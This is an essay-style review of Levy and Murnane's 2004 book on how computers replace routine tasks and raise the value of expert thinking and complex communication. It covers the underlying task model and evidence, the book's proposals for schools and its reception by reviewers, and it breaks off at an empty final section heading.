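# Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's The New Division of Labor (2004)

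## Computers and jobs before the book, 1964 to 2003

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the American labour economists Frank Levy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Richard Murnane of the Harvard Graduate School of Education examine how computers change human work. They argue that computers take over tasks that people can write out as explicit rules, which shrinks clerical and factory employment without causing mass unemployment. They also argue that work that can't be reduced to rules becomes more valuable, above all expert thinking (solving new problems that have no rule-based solution) and complex communication (drawing out information and conveying a particular interpretation of it).

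Levy and Murnane asked which tasks people do better than computers, which tasks computers do better, what well-paid work that leaves for people now and in the future, and how people can learn the skills to do it. The book grew out of their earlier economics research with David Autor, a colleague of Levy's at MIT, according to MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

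### The 1964 forecast of mass unemployment

The book opens with a failed forecast. On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals, in weapons, human rights and production. The committee's scholars, writers and activists included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They worried most about production. They called the combination of computers and self-regulating machines "cybernation", and expected it to bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

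The committee based its argument more on incomes than on engineering. Most people can buy goods only because they have a job, so when a machine replaces a worker, businesses also lose a customer. They then make fewer goods, and other workers lose their jobs. As evidence, the committee pointed to output per hour, which had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 percent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count, which left out many who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, it credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. The committee thought that full employment was not coming back, and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

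By May 1966 unemployment had fallen below 4 percent and was still dropping, as Herbert Simon, an economist and artificial intelligence researcher, pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He was answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, one of the memorandum's signers. Simon agreed that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed them out of employment altogether. He concluded that economic institutions, rather than technology, set the level of employment.

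The fear nevertheless returned in the mid-1990s, when the science writer Jeremy Rifkin forecast that computers would eliminate tens of millions of jobs. In *Rethinking Education in the Information Age*, Feinberg (2004) presents Murnane's work with Levy as a reply to Rifkin.

Levy and Murnane credit the 1964 committee with seeing that computers would replace people in an ever wider range of tasks. They think it was wrong to expect that computers would soon process information in all the ways that people do. This criticism is fair but incomplete, because the committee also assumed that displaced workers would find nothing new to do. Levy and Murnane address that assumption in *Education and the Changing Job Market* (2004). Half of the American workforce farmed in 1880 and less than 3 percent did in 2004, but the decline did not lead to unemployment because people moved into hundreds of jobs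 that had not existed before.

The memorandum has held up better where it quotes the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, who saw the workforce splitting into people with wanted skills and people without them. Apart from the permanent joblessness, this is close to the divide that Levy and Murnane described forty years later.

### Simon's forecast of a different mix of jobs

Simon had made his own forecast in 1960, in the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) reconstructs his argument, which rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation.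 Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand workers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster than both.

Simon therefore expected the mix of jobs to shift away from blue-collar and clerical work, without mass unemployment. He also expected a larger share of people to work in occupations where face-to-face service matters, though he was much less sure which ones. Levy and Murnane judged him "largely right", because American employment had since moved in the directions he predicted.

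In their first chapter, Levy and Murnane do not mention the forecast that Simon got wrong in the same essay. He thought that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to perform every human function in organisations. As Langlois notes, Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, and thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to match. His forecast about jobs survives this error because it would hold even if computers were good at every task, as long as their lead over people was larger in some tasks than in others. Levy and Murnane argue instead that people keep certain tasks because nobody can write the rules a computer would need.

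### The hollowing-out of employment and the college wage gap

In 1970 more than half of employed American adults held blue-collar or clerical jobs, many of them open to people with only a high school diploma. Levy and Murnane report that the share had fallen below 40 percent by 2004. Employment grew instead at both ends of the pay scale. Janitors, cafeteria workers and security guards made up a larger share of workers, and the share of managers, doctors, engineers, teachers and technicians grew even more. Levy and Murnane call this the hollowing-out of the occupational structure.

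The pattern persisted after 2000, but the mix of jobs was less favorable. By Levy and Murnane's count, the economy lost 2.2 million blue-collar jobs and 900,000 administrative support jobs between June 2000 and June 2004. It gained 1.9 million technical, professional and managerial jobs and 2 million low-paid service jobs.

The pay gap between college and high school graduates also widened. In 1979 the average thirty-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned 17 percent more than a man of the same age with a high school diploma. By 2004 the gap was over 50 percent, and it was wider for women. Levy and Murnane connect this trend to the loss of clerical and machine-operating jobs. Workers with enough skill can move up when these jobs disappear, while those without it must compete for unskilled work, where wages are falling.

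Economists already knew that industries and firms that adopted computers employed more graduates, and they often described this as "skill-biased technical change". In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that this term only labels the correlation. They wanted to know what computers do, or what people do with them, that increases demand for educated workers.

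### A model of routine and nonroutine tasks

Their answer starts from tasks instead of jobs or diplomas. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to write them down. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell." It also divides tasks into manual and cognitive (information-processing), which gives four categories.

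| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers substitute for workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers complement workers. |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers do little of either. |

A computer substitutes for workers when it does their task in their place, and complements them when it makes their work more productive. For example, a fast search of past cases improves a lawyer's research. The same computer can do both in one office.

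Autor and colleagues then turn the grid into a small model of the economy. They leave out nonroutine manual work, and write output $Q$ as

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks in production. Routine labour and computers simply add together, so either can do the other's work. Nonroutine labour multiplies the total, so it becomes more productive as routine work becomes more plentiful.

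The only outside force in the model is the falling price of computing. A firm will not pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls in step with that price. Routine work gets cheaper, whether done by people or computers, and firms use more of it, which raises the value of the nonroutine work that goes with it. If $\beta$ is one half, each 1 percent fall in the price of computing lowers the routine wage by 1 percent and raises the nonroutine wage by about 1 percent. Workers differ in how good they are at the two kinds of task, and those near the margin switch to nonroutine work. The economy ends up with more routine work but fewer people doing it. Demand for graduates rises because they tend to have the advantage in nonroutine tasks.

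Everyone faces the same price for computers, so researchers need another prediction to test the model. Industries with a lot of routine work have the most to gain from cheap computing, so they should buy more of it, and their workers' tasks should change more.

### Measuring tasks from job descriptions

To test this, Autor and colleagues needed a record of what people did at work over several decades. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a federal handbook for which Labor Department examiners visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The researchers chose five of these scores to represent different types of task. They used mathematical requirements for nonroutine analytic tasks and responsibility for "direction, control, and planning" for nonroutine interactive tasks. They used work requiring set limits, tolerances or standards for routine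 cognitive tasks, finger dexterity for routine manual tasks, and coordination of eye, hand and foot for nonroutine manual tasks.

They attached these scores to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998 and converted each score to a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so the average for every task in 1960 was 50. In most of the analysis, they held each occupation's scores at their 1977 level and tracked people moving between occupations. They separately compared the 1977 and 1991 editions to see how the occupations themselves changed.

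The proxies are rough because finger dexterity is not the same as following rules, and the handbook covered service jobs thinly. When the authors tried broader composites of the scores, the overall pattern held, but the link between computers and routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

### What the 2003 paper found

Between 1970 and 1998, nonroutine interactive work rose by 11.5 percentile points and nonroutine analytic work by 6.8. Routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, so their decline began at about the time computers spread.

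The results across industries matched the model's predictions. If routine tasks made up ten percentage points more of one industry's work than another's in 1960, the share of its workers using a computer by 1997 was, on average, about 13 percentage points higher. Autor and colleagues found no significant relationship between computerisation and the shift from routine to nonroutine tasks for the 1960s, but from the 1970s on, the industries that computerised fastest also shifted furthest. Computer use could account for the whole average decline in routine work within industries in the 1990s, but it never accounted for more than 12 percent of the difference between industries in any decade.

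The work people did within the same job title also changed. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers; by 2000 many also trained new staff and did research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, those with larger increases in computer use lost more routine cognitive work and gained more nonroutine cognitive work. Changes in routine manual work were not related to increases in computer use.

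The paper is less helpful on the lowest-paid jobs. Nonroutine manual work, which includes cleaning, declined in every decade by the authors' measure, although the book later reported relatively more janitors and guards. The authorsregarded the decline as evidence neither for nor against their model, which makes no prediction about such work.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) states in its abstract that task shifts explain 60 percent of the rising demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998. That figure needs care, because in the body of the paper the task changes attributed to computers explain 20 to 25 percent over the whole period, counting only movement between occupations. The paper's range of 60 to 90 percent covers only 1980 to 1998, includes changes within occupations, and uses the task changes that computerisation predicts. With the changes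 actually observed, the paper's figures imply about 40 percent for 1980 to 1998, on the standard assumption about how easily employers can swap graduates for other workers. The 2001 working-paper version had put the share at 30 to 40 percent for 1970 to 1998.

### Computers as a cause

Autor and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would compare two identical and separate economies, with computer prices collapsing in only one. Instead, they have correlations whose timing and pattern across industries fit their explanation. Firms decide on computers and on the organisation of work together, so a firm that was reorganising anyway might buy computers as part of the plan. Autor and colleagues accept this, and call their estimate of the effect on graduates' jobs "primarily illustrative".

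A rival explanation is that employers may have created more analytic and managerial jobs because more workers could fill them, as Americans stayed longer in education and more women built careers. The authors answer that tasks shifted within groups as well as between them. High school graduates in fast-computerising industries also moved away from routine work, and the results were similar for men and women. The wage gap also counts against a pure supply explanation, since a growing supply of college graduates should by itself have lowered their pay advantage.

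The timing of the wage gap is harder to explain by computers. David Card and John DiNardo published a critique of the technology explanation in 2002, which the paper cites in a footnote but does not discuss. In the paper's own estimates, demand for graduates relative to other workers grew by about 4.7 percent a year in the 1980s and by only 2.8 percent a year from 1990 to 1998, although the shift away from routine tasks was faster in the later period. Computer-driven movement between occupations explains roughly 15 percent of the growth in the 1980s and 36 percent in the 1990s. A larger role for computers in the 1980s therefore depends on changes within occupations, and the evidence for those changes is how the examiners revised their descriptions of jobs between 1977 and 1991.

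## The 2004 argument: what computers can and cannot do

The 2003 paper started from the assumption that computers take over routine tasks. In the book, Levy and Murnane explain why computers take those tasks and leave others. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All human work involves processing information. A chef tastes a sauce, or a farmer looks at the sky for rain, and then decides what to do next.
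2. Computers process information by following rules.
3. People process some information in ways that nobody can write out as rules.
4. People therefore keep an advantage over computers in work that depends on this kind of processing.

Levy and Murnane apply the argument to manual work as well as office work, because a carpenter who feels the hammer hit the nail is also processing information.

### Boarding passes and mortgages

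At an airport, a self-service kiosk can issue a boarding pass because the task breaks down into a few steps, which Levy and Murnane list in *Education and the Changing Job Market*:

1. Read the account number on the passenger's credit card.
2. If the number matches no reservation in the database, reject the request. If it matches one, go on to step 3.
3. If the passenger has no seat assignment, show the available seats and ask the passenger to choose one.
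4. Once the passenger has a seat, complete the transaction.

None of these steps takes judgment. Levy and Murnane's 2005 paper *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, adapted from the book, adds that the kiosk can send the passenger to a desk agent whenever something unexpected happens. The airline therefore needs rules only for ordinary cases and can keep a few agents for the rest.

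Mortgage underwriters, who accept or reject loan applications, could make a good living in the 1980s. By 2004 software did almost all of this work, although its rules did not come from underwriters explaining their decisions. Statisticians at Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, took a large sample of past loans and estimated how well fourteen items on the application predicted a default within four years. They used a standard statistical model called logit, which has the form

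$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{14}x_{14})}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of default, each $x$ is an item on the application, and the $b$ terms are weights estimated from the old loans. To assess a new application, the software puts its fourteen items into the equation. The sample included only loans that lenders had approved, so it held no information about how rejected applicants would have done. Levy and Murnane thought this made little practical difference.

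Levy and Murnane call the boarding-pass steps deductive rules, because they follow from the logic of the task, and the mortgage equation an inductive rule, because it comes from past cases. Judging a new case by its likeness to earlier ones is pattern recognition, and computers in 2004 could already do some of it. Banks used inductive rules to flag suspicious credit card purchases, and MIT's switchboard used them to match a caller's spoken words to a name in the directory. In their 2004 article, Levy and Murnane include "simple pattern recognition" among the things computers do well, so their boundary between what computers can and cannot do was never one between rules and patterns.

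The book also describes floor traders at the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange. Programmers can write the core of a trading floor's work as a rule that matches two orders if one trader's bid is at least as high as another's asking price. The exchange cleared its trading floors in 2000, under pressure from online technology and a German-Swiss competitor. Zaloom writes in *Out of the Pits* that some of the traders went to trading rooms elsewhere in the city and others to the unemployment office.

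### The truck driver's left turn

Levy and Murnane use driving a truck in traffic as their example of a task at the other extreme. They describe the driver as taking in a constant stream of sights, sounds and physical sensations, in a passage that Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quote in *Race Against the Machine* (2011). A programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors, but a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that Levy and Murnane find it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

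This is a claim about how hard the rules are to find. In the 2005 paper, Levy and Murnane call it "unlikely" that anyone could determine them, and say that nobody can put such tasks into rules "at least today". Neither statement rules out automated driving forever. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Yuval Noah Harari states the claim more strongly, reporting that they gave truck driving as a job that could not possibly be automated in the foreseeable future. Still, Levy and Murnane expected computers to have little effect on the share of people who do work such as driving, so they were at least confident that automated driving was not close.

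The 2005 paper separates two obstacles that are both present in the driver's case. The first is getting information into a form that a computer can use. A doctor notices when a patient avoids eye contact or breaks off a sentence, and a driver feels the brake pedal, but neither perception is easy to record as data. The second is finding the rules for processing the information. Levy and Murnane use "pure pattern recognition" for tasks that nobody can yet express in deductive or inductive rules.

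In another of their examples, two radiologists inserted a stent, a small tube, into a bulging artery near a young man's brain. A computer followed rules to turn X-ray measurements into an image of his blood vessels. The radiologists used that image to guide their hands, a skill nobody could write as rules. Fifteen years earlier, the imaging didn't exist and surgeons would not have attempted the operation, so in this case the computer created work for specialists.

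### Does an unstated rule stop a machine?

To explain why people cannot state the rules for such tasks, Levy and Murnane rely on Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. They compare the problem to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The child will fall a few times before learning, whatever the parent says.

This shows that people can't always explain their skills. That would prevent a machine from acquiring those skills only if machines had to get their rules from people who could state them, and Levy and Murnane's own examples contradict that. Few people could explain how they recognise a friend's voice, but the 2005 paper says that this ability rests on inductive rules. The mortgage equation didn't require underwriters to describe how they think. In UCSF Health's *AI and Cardiology*, the cardiologist Rima Arnaout makes the same distinction between traditional programs, which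 apply rules that people specify, and machine learning, in which "the algorithm comes up with the rules."

Levy and Murnane are left with the narrower claim that in 2004 nobody could estimate the rules for driving or surgery from examples either. That was reasonable at the time, but it depends on the available data, sensors, computing power and statistical methods, all of which can improve. Polanyi's remark about people would remain true however good the machines became.

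The 2005 paper gives an example of this kind of progress. Software was already grading student essays using researchers' estimates of the patterns of word use that experts recognise as good writing. Levy and Murnane noted that it could not tell the prose of E. B. White, an American essayist admired for his style, from merely adequate writing. Even so, the software was doing part of a writing teacher's job, although no one had fully stated what makes writing good.

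### Expert thinking

The book follows several people at work. De Gruyter Brill, which offers the book online, lists among them a car mechanic, a cardiologist, a pair of chefs, a financial adviser and a customer service representative.

Levy and Murnane use the mechanic to explain expert thinking. Programmers can write rules only for problems they foresee, so people have to solve the new ones. In the 2005 paper's example, a customer brings in a new Ford Taurus whose power seat doesn't work. The technician connects a diagnostic computer, which checks for the faults that Ford's engineers anticipated, such as a bad switch, a broken wire or a failed motor. But a new car's many electronic components can interact in ways the engineers did not expect. If that has happened, the computer finds no fault, and the technician has to solve the problem another way, perhaps by remembering a similar car.

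Other examples of expert thinking in the paper are diagnosing a patient with strange symptoms and creating a dish from whatever is fresh at the market that morning. Levy told MIT News that "there are very educated people with dirty hands," and the mechanic's case shows that the skill is not limited to people with degrees.

Experts also use rules, but they first have to decide which ones apply. A mechanical engineer is valuable because she can see which mathematical model fits a practical problem. Once she has chosen the model, a computer does the calculation. Levy and Murnane think she makes that choice largely by analogy with earlier problems. John Alic, who commented on a draft of the 2005 paper, told them that this is better called case-based reasoning. He added that it takes a long time to develop and may be of little use outside the field where a person learned it. If he is right, workers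 who lose their jobs to computers will find it hard to become experts in something else.

Part of the argument is also true by definition. Expert thinking covers only problems without rule-based solutions, so a problem stops counting once someone finds rules for it. The claim that expert thinking stays human is therefore untestable, though researchers can still test whether enough of these problems remain to employ large numbers of people at good wages.

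### Complex communication

Levy and Murnane argue that complex communication, such as teaching or selling, is hard to program because the same words can mean different things in different contexts.

*The New Division of Labor* includes a well-known story about the novelist Victor Hugo and the importance of context. According to The Independent's *Science*, Hugo was on holiday and anxious to know how *Les Misérables* was selling, so he sent his publisher a letter containing only a question mark. The publisher understood because both men were thinking about the same thing. By contrast, an eight-year-old given a calculus textbook has all the information but understands none of it. Levy and Murnane say that many internet companies of the late 1990s failed because they assumed customers would interpret information exactly as intended.

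The hard part of selling is gaining the customer's trust. A customer who is told that he looks perfect in lime green trousers cannot tell from the words alone whether the salesperson is being honest. The salesperson convinces him by watching his reactions, correcting misunderstandings quickly and smiling at the right moments. Customers who already know what they want don't need a salesperson and can order from a website, so Levy and Murnane warned that sales jobs might not keep growing as fast as they had.

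Customer service can fall on either side of the boundary, which depends on how firms organise work as well as on what computers can do. Simon pointed out in 1960 that an organisation can reduce ambiguity by standardising the situation. MIT's switchboard software worked because it told callers to give a first and last name. It would have found it much harder to handle a caller who rambled about a physics professor, possibly called Smith. Employers can therefore redesign a conversation until simple rules are enough, without waiting for software that can converse.

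### Offshoring and the janitor's job

In the book's first chapter, Levy and Murnane describe a General Electric technician who came to a suburban house in June 2003 to repair an ice-maker. He apologised for having had to call for directions, and blamed the missing address on a call centre that had just moved from India to Costa Rica. In fact, speech recognition software had taken the call, and it could not yet understand a street address. Levy and Murnane tell the story because the American operator who would have taken the call in 1990 loses the work whether it goes to a foreign call centre or to software.

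The technician's mistake was natural because work that can be written down as a script is easy both to automate and to send abroad. A worker in another country can follow the script with little risk of misunderstanding, and the employer can easily check the results. Simple tax returns went both to accountants overseas and to programs such as TurboTax. Boeing's design software produced instructions for computer-controlled machine tools, which could then make aircraft parts in China, Japan or Italy.

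Some work that is hard to reduce to rules can still move abroad. Timothy Noah, in *The Great Divergence* (2012), describes the economist Alan Blinder's distinction between services that must be delivered in person and those that can be delivered electronically. Reading medical scans takes expert judgment, but a radiologist can do it from another country. So expert thinking protected workers less from foreign competition than from computers.

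Janitors' jobs are protected from both offshoring and computerization, because buildings must be cleaned on site and the work depends on seeing. A janitor who enters an unfamiliar room has to turn a flat image on the retina into a sense of three-dimensional space. The image alone isn't enough, because a four-foot chair ten feet away looks the same size as a forty-foot chair a hundred feet away. The janitor can tell which it is only from experience with chairs. Computers could play good chess in 1964, but in 2004 they still could not cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do.

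Janitors are badly paid even though machines can't replace them, because many people can do the job and more compete for it when clerical and factory jobs disappear. Being hard to automate protects a job but not its wage, so Levy and Murnane present expert thinking and complex communication as the route to good pay.

### Full employment and the moving boundary

Levy and Murnane expected no mass unemployment because they did not think the economy contained a fixed amount of work. U.S. employment grew by 56 million, or 70 percent, between 1969 and 1999, while computers spread through offices and factories. Some of the growth came from new kinds of work, as it had when farming declined. People sold mobile phones and installed internet connections, for example. Computers also made complicated mutual funds possible, and people had to work out what those funds were worth.

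These figures show that thirty years of computerisation did not cause mass unemployment, but they aren't evidence of what would happen if computers could also do the new jobs. Levy and Murnane worried about the speed of change, because employers can change the skills they want much faster than workers can learn them. People who lose mid-wage jobs may therefore be stuck in low-paid ones for years.

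Levy and Murnane expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep shifting in the same direction as computer scientists extended what machines could do. They predicted that this would make expert thinking and complex communication more important as sources of well-paid work. They wrote that what was true of rising skill requirements in 2004 "will be even more true tomorrow."

Their economic reason for this forecast is competition between firms. *Book review* (2005), in the *International Review of Social History*, highlights their point that a computerised task is easy to copy and so "invites intense competition". A firm that relies on such a task soon has rivals doing it at the same low cost. To stay ahead, it has to develop new products and persuade people to buy them. In a passage quoted in Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019), Levy and Murnane conclude that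 this drive for new products keeps expert thinking and complex communication in strong demand.

This supports the idea that value moves towards whatever computers can't yet do. It gives less reason to think that expert thinking and complex communication will be the last tasks left to people. The 2005 paper classes both writing a legal brief and turning left against traffic as tasks that nobody could express as rules, and its argument gives no basis for predicting which one computers will learn first.

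## Schools, training and policy, and what reviewers said in 2004 and 2005

In the last part of the book, Levy and Murnane discuss how people can learn expert thinking and complex communication. Their advice to schools is fairly traditional. They recommend teaching reading and mathematics well, keeping the existing subjects, and changing how teachers teach them.

### Why reading and mathematics come first

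Levy and Murnane call reading and mathematics enabling skills because people need them to learn expert thinking and complex communication. Nobody can solve a new problem without knowing a good deal about its field, and Levy and Murnane (2004) explain in *Preparing Students for Work in a Computer-Filled Economy* that students use reading and mathematics to acquire that knowledge. Levy and Murnane also value writing because it is a large part of complex communication.

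Enabling skills also help people change jobs. Greg Downey (2005), reviewing the book in the *International Review of Social History*, quotes its claim that "rapid job change raises the value of verbal and quantitative literacy". Levy and Murnane add that these skills are "necessary but not sufficient for economic success".

In a June 2004 interview, Levy and Murnane said that teachers can develop expert thinking and complex communication in English, history or science, so the two skills need not compete for space in the timetable. They did not want either skill to become a school subject of its own.

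Their example comes from a 2001 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. A teacher asks two pupils when the battle of the Spanish Armada took place, how they know, and why it matters. One pupil gives the correct year, 1588, but memorised it for an exam and has no idea why the battle matters. The other estimates about 1590, reasoning that the English began to settle Virginia just after 1600 and would not have dared to while Spain controlled the seas. Because expeditions take time to organise, the pupil concludes that England must have become the stronger naval power in the late 1500s. The pupil adds that the battle was a turning point in the relative importance of England and Spain.

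Murnane used the same example in a public talk at Harvard in May 2004, which the Harvard Gazette covered in *The computer ate my job* (2004). He pointed out that anyone with Google can find the date almost at once. But the second pupil needs facts too, because the argument depends on knowing something about Virginia and Spain. On an exam that asks only for the year, the pupil who understands nothing outscores the one who understands the history. Murnane himself warned Feinberg that students may be poorly prepared if exams ask only what happened and not why.

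Learning to reason well about the Armada may not help anyone repair a car. If expertise stays within its own field, as John Alic warned, schools can't teach expert thinking as a general ability that pupils can use in any job. This objection is weaker against the case for enabling skills, since people use reading and mathematics to learn almost any kind of work.

Levy and Murnane gave computer skills a small place in their plan, although more than half of American workers used a computer at work by 2004, up from 24 percent in 1984. Young people quickly learned to use a word processor or search the internet, and training programmes in firms suggested that older people could learn fairly fast too. Levy and Murnane thought the remaining digital divide lay between students who could do valuable work with a computer and those who could not. A 1999 National Research Council report listed abilities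 this work requires, including sustained reasoning, testing solutions and judging information, all of which people needed before computers existed.

### IBM, Cisco and the Murphy School

Levy and Murnane use two companies and an elementary school to show how people can learn these skills.

IBM's Basic Blue training course taught new managers the company's basic policies through text on the web, which worked as long as IBM gave them a reason to read it. Text was not enough to teach them how to handle a talented but disruptive employee, which Levy and Murnane said required classroom role-playing and case studies led by a skilled instructor. Moving the routine teaching online left more classroom time for the teaching that depends on people.

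IBM managers also practiced coaching outside the classroom. *IBM*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, describes an online simulation with eight 20-minute scenarios that branch according to how the manager coaches. Like MIT's switchboard software, the simulation makes a conversation manageable for a computer by limiting what can happen in it, whereas an instructor can also respond to something no one planned for.

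The most striking figure for the course is in *IBM's Basic Blue e-learning Initiative Delivers a 2284 percent ROI* (2001), by the analyst firm Nucleus Research. The report attributes the rapid return to lower spending on travel and other training costs. Nucleus Research also reported that managers remembered more and finished their modules sooner. But a company can save on travel without its managers getting better at dealing with difficult employees.

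The Cisco Networking Academies teach high school and college students to design, build and troubleshoot computer networks. According to the Christensen Institute's *Cisco Networking Academy* (2014), a case study by Meredith Liu, Cisco started the programme after finding in 1996 that too few people were qualified to build and run networks. The company wrote an online curriculum, offered it to schools and colleges, and used a common system of tests to keep standards consistent between sites. By 2014 more than five million students had taken part, and the academies were giving about a million online tests a month. These numbers show that a company can spread a technical course very widely, but not how many students found jobs in networking or how many would have done so without the course.

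Most pupils at the Richard J. Murphy Elementary School in Boston came from low-income families. In a policy brief drawn from the book, Levy and Murnane (2005) report dramatic improvements in the school's standardised test results. Levy told MIT News about some of the changes the school had made. It gave teachers of the same grade a shared free period to work on the curriculum together. A staff member also put many pages of state test results into spreadsheets so teachers could see exactly which topics pupils had done badly on. Levy said that even these basic changes took an excellent principal and committed teachers.

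The Murphy School example shows how a school can use test results to improve its teaching, but not how often the approach works. Levy and Murnane chose the school as an example of success, and other schools may have made the same changes without much benefit. When a school is picked for its rising scores, part of the rise may also be due to luck or a change in its intake.

During the same period, Boston's superintendent from 1995 to 2006, Thomas Payzant, also introduced new curricula in every subject and sent coaches and extra teaching resources into schools, according to Harvard's Public Education Leadership Project. Any of these changes could have raised the Murphy School's scores. To isolate the effect of organising teaching around test results, researchers would need to compare the school with similar Boston schools that had the same coaches and curricula but did not organise their teaching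 this way.

### Standards, schools and compensation

The Murphy School is Levy and Murnane's main example of standards-based reform, which sets common learning goals, tests pupils against them and holds schools to account for the results. Massachusetts and almost every other state had adopted some version of it by 2005. Levy and Murnane trace its appeal to disappointment with the results of higher spending. Between 1970 and 1990, average spending per pupil in American public schools rose by 73 percent after inflation and the number of pupils per teacher fell, but test scores did not rise much, and state legislators were losing patience. Levy and Murnane wanted schools to set clear goals, organise their teaching to meet them, and measure progress often enough to catch pupils who were falling behind.

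Murnane did not think pressure on schools would be enough. In his talk, he said that incentives work only if people already know how to do what is asked of them, and that American schools had never managed to teach expert thinking and complex communication to all students. Levy and Murnane make a similar point in their brief. They name seven essential components behind the Murphy School's gains and warn that putting them all in place is hard.

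These caveats make their position more realistic, but also harder to test. If a school adopts standards and its scores do not improve, a supporter can always reply that one of the seven components was missing.

Levy and Murnane learned from the training at IBM and Cisco, but they did not think the country could rely on firms to teach enabling skills. The two cases suggest why, since IBM was training people it had already chosen as managers and Cisco needed more people who could work with the kind of equipment it sold. Neither company had much reason to teach children to read, so Levy and Murnane left enabling skills mainly to schools. They expected the pay gap between college and high school graduates to narrow if schools prepared more students to succeed in college.

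Better schools come too late to help a clerk who has already lost a job to a computer. Levy and Murnane proposed that "the better-off pay compensation through taxes or charity". They did not expect the market to do this, because the market was creating the winners and losers. In his talk, Murnane said that policy should reduce the pain of losing a job without weakening incentives. He also strongly supported universal health care, which would have mattered a great deal to Americans who got their health insurance through an employer.

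Levy and Murnane left compensation as a general principle, and as Downey observes, their most specific proposal was standards-based education. Compensation through charity would depend on the goodwill of the people who had gained, unlike the guaranteed income that the 1964 committee wanted.

### Reviews in 2004 and 2005

Reviewers liked the account of computers and work, and those who objected to anything usually objected to the part about schools.

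In June 2004 the Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book a "fascinating examination of the new labor market" and praised its clear writing. The review is mostly summary. The reviewer repeats the book's warning that students may lack the skills for the new jobs unless schools change what they teach, but does not discuss whether the proposed reforms would work.

Information Age, a British technology magazine, reviewed the paperback, which came out in September 2005. The reviewer found the book compelling but thought the argument weakened when Levy and Murnane moved from economics to criticizing American schools. The reviewer's complaint was about focus, and he or she did not identify a mistake in what they say about education.

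Downey, who studies the history of information work, called the book engaging and accessible, and found Levy and Murnane's distinction between jobs that computers replace and jobs that computers improve useful. But he thought the schools chapter was "all too brief and overly anecdotal".

He particularly disliked the use of national averages for school spending. He pointed out that standards varied widely between states and that school districts applied them differently. He wanted Levy and Murnane to consider spending in relation to local wealth, the cost of living and the special needs of pupils. This is a strong objection because if schools spent much of the extra money on pupils with special needs, for example, average scores might barely move even though the money did some good.

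Downey also judged standards-based education "neither consistent in conception nor proven in practice". The National Academy of Education's *Standards Assessments Accountability White Paper* supports the first criticism, describing "great confusion" over what standards mean in practice. People often mixed up descriptions of what pupils should know with the scores they needed to pass a test. On the second criticism, Levy and Murnane themselves admit in the book that no state had much more than ten years' experience with standards.

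Other specialists read the early evidence more favourably. In *Getting Back on Course*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, two education researchers accept that much of the data was in dispute but conclude that achievement was rising, especially among the most disadvantaged students in the poorest districts. Some of their evidence came from districts that worked with their own institute at the University of Pittsburgh, so they were not disinterested.

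Downey's other complaints are about what the book leaves out. He wanted to know how computers affect the mix of men and women, and of young and old, in particular jobs. He also asked about work that spreads into leisure time, and about benefits that firms stop providing and leave to the state or the individual. Other countries appear in the book only as places that receive American work. The most important omission for Levy and Murnane's argument is how time and place limit retraining and moving house, because their hopes for displaced workers depend on whether a worker of fifty, say, can do either.

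Downey credited Levy and Murnane with not presenting computers in classrooms as a cure. They write that computers can help analyse test scores or spread a new curriculum, but that most of what schools need "require[s] sustained human effort".

The publisher's page at De Gruyter Brill makes the reviews look more flattering than they were. It quotes Downey's praise for a "very readable introduction", then an ellipsis, then his remark that newcomers will find the book engaging. The ellipsis replaces two sentences in which Downey explains why better-informed readers might be disappointed. The page also quotes Nicole Gelinas of the *New York Post*, who tells readers to remember how few of New York City's eighth-graders can read and do basic maths, and the economics writer David Warsh, who admired Levy and Murnane for studying real workplaces, which he thought sophisticated economists rarely did.

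The publisher also prints endorsements from Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, Murnane's university; John Reed, interim chairman of the New York Stock Exchange; and the economists James Rebitzer and John Bound. The endorsements show that prominent people thought the subject important, but they are not independent reviews, and none includes a test of the argument.

### Later evidence on standards

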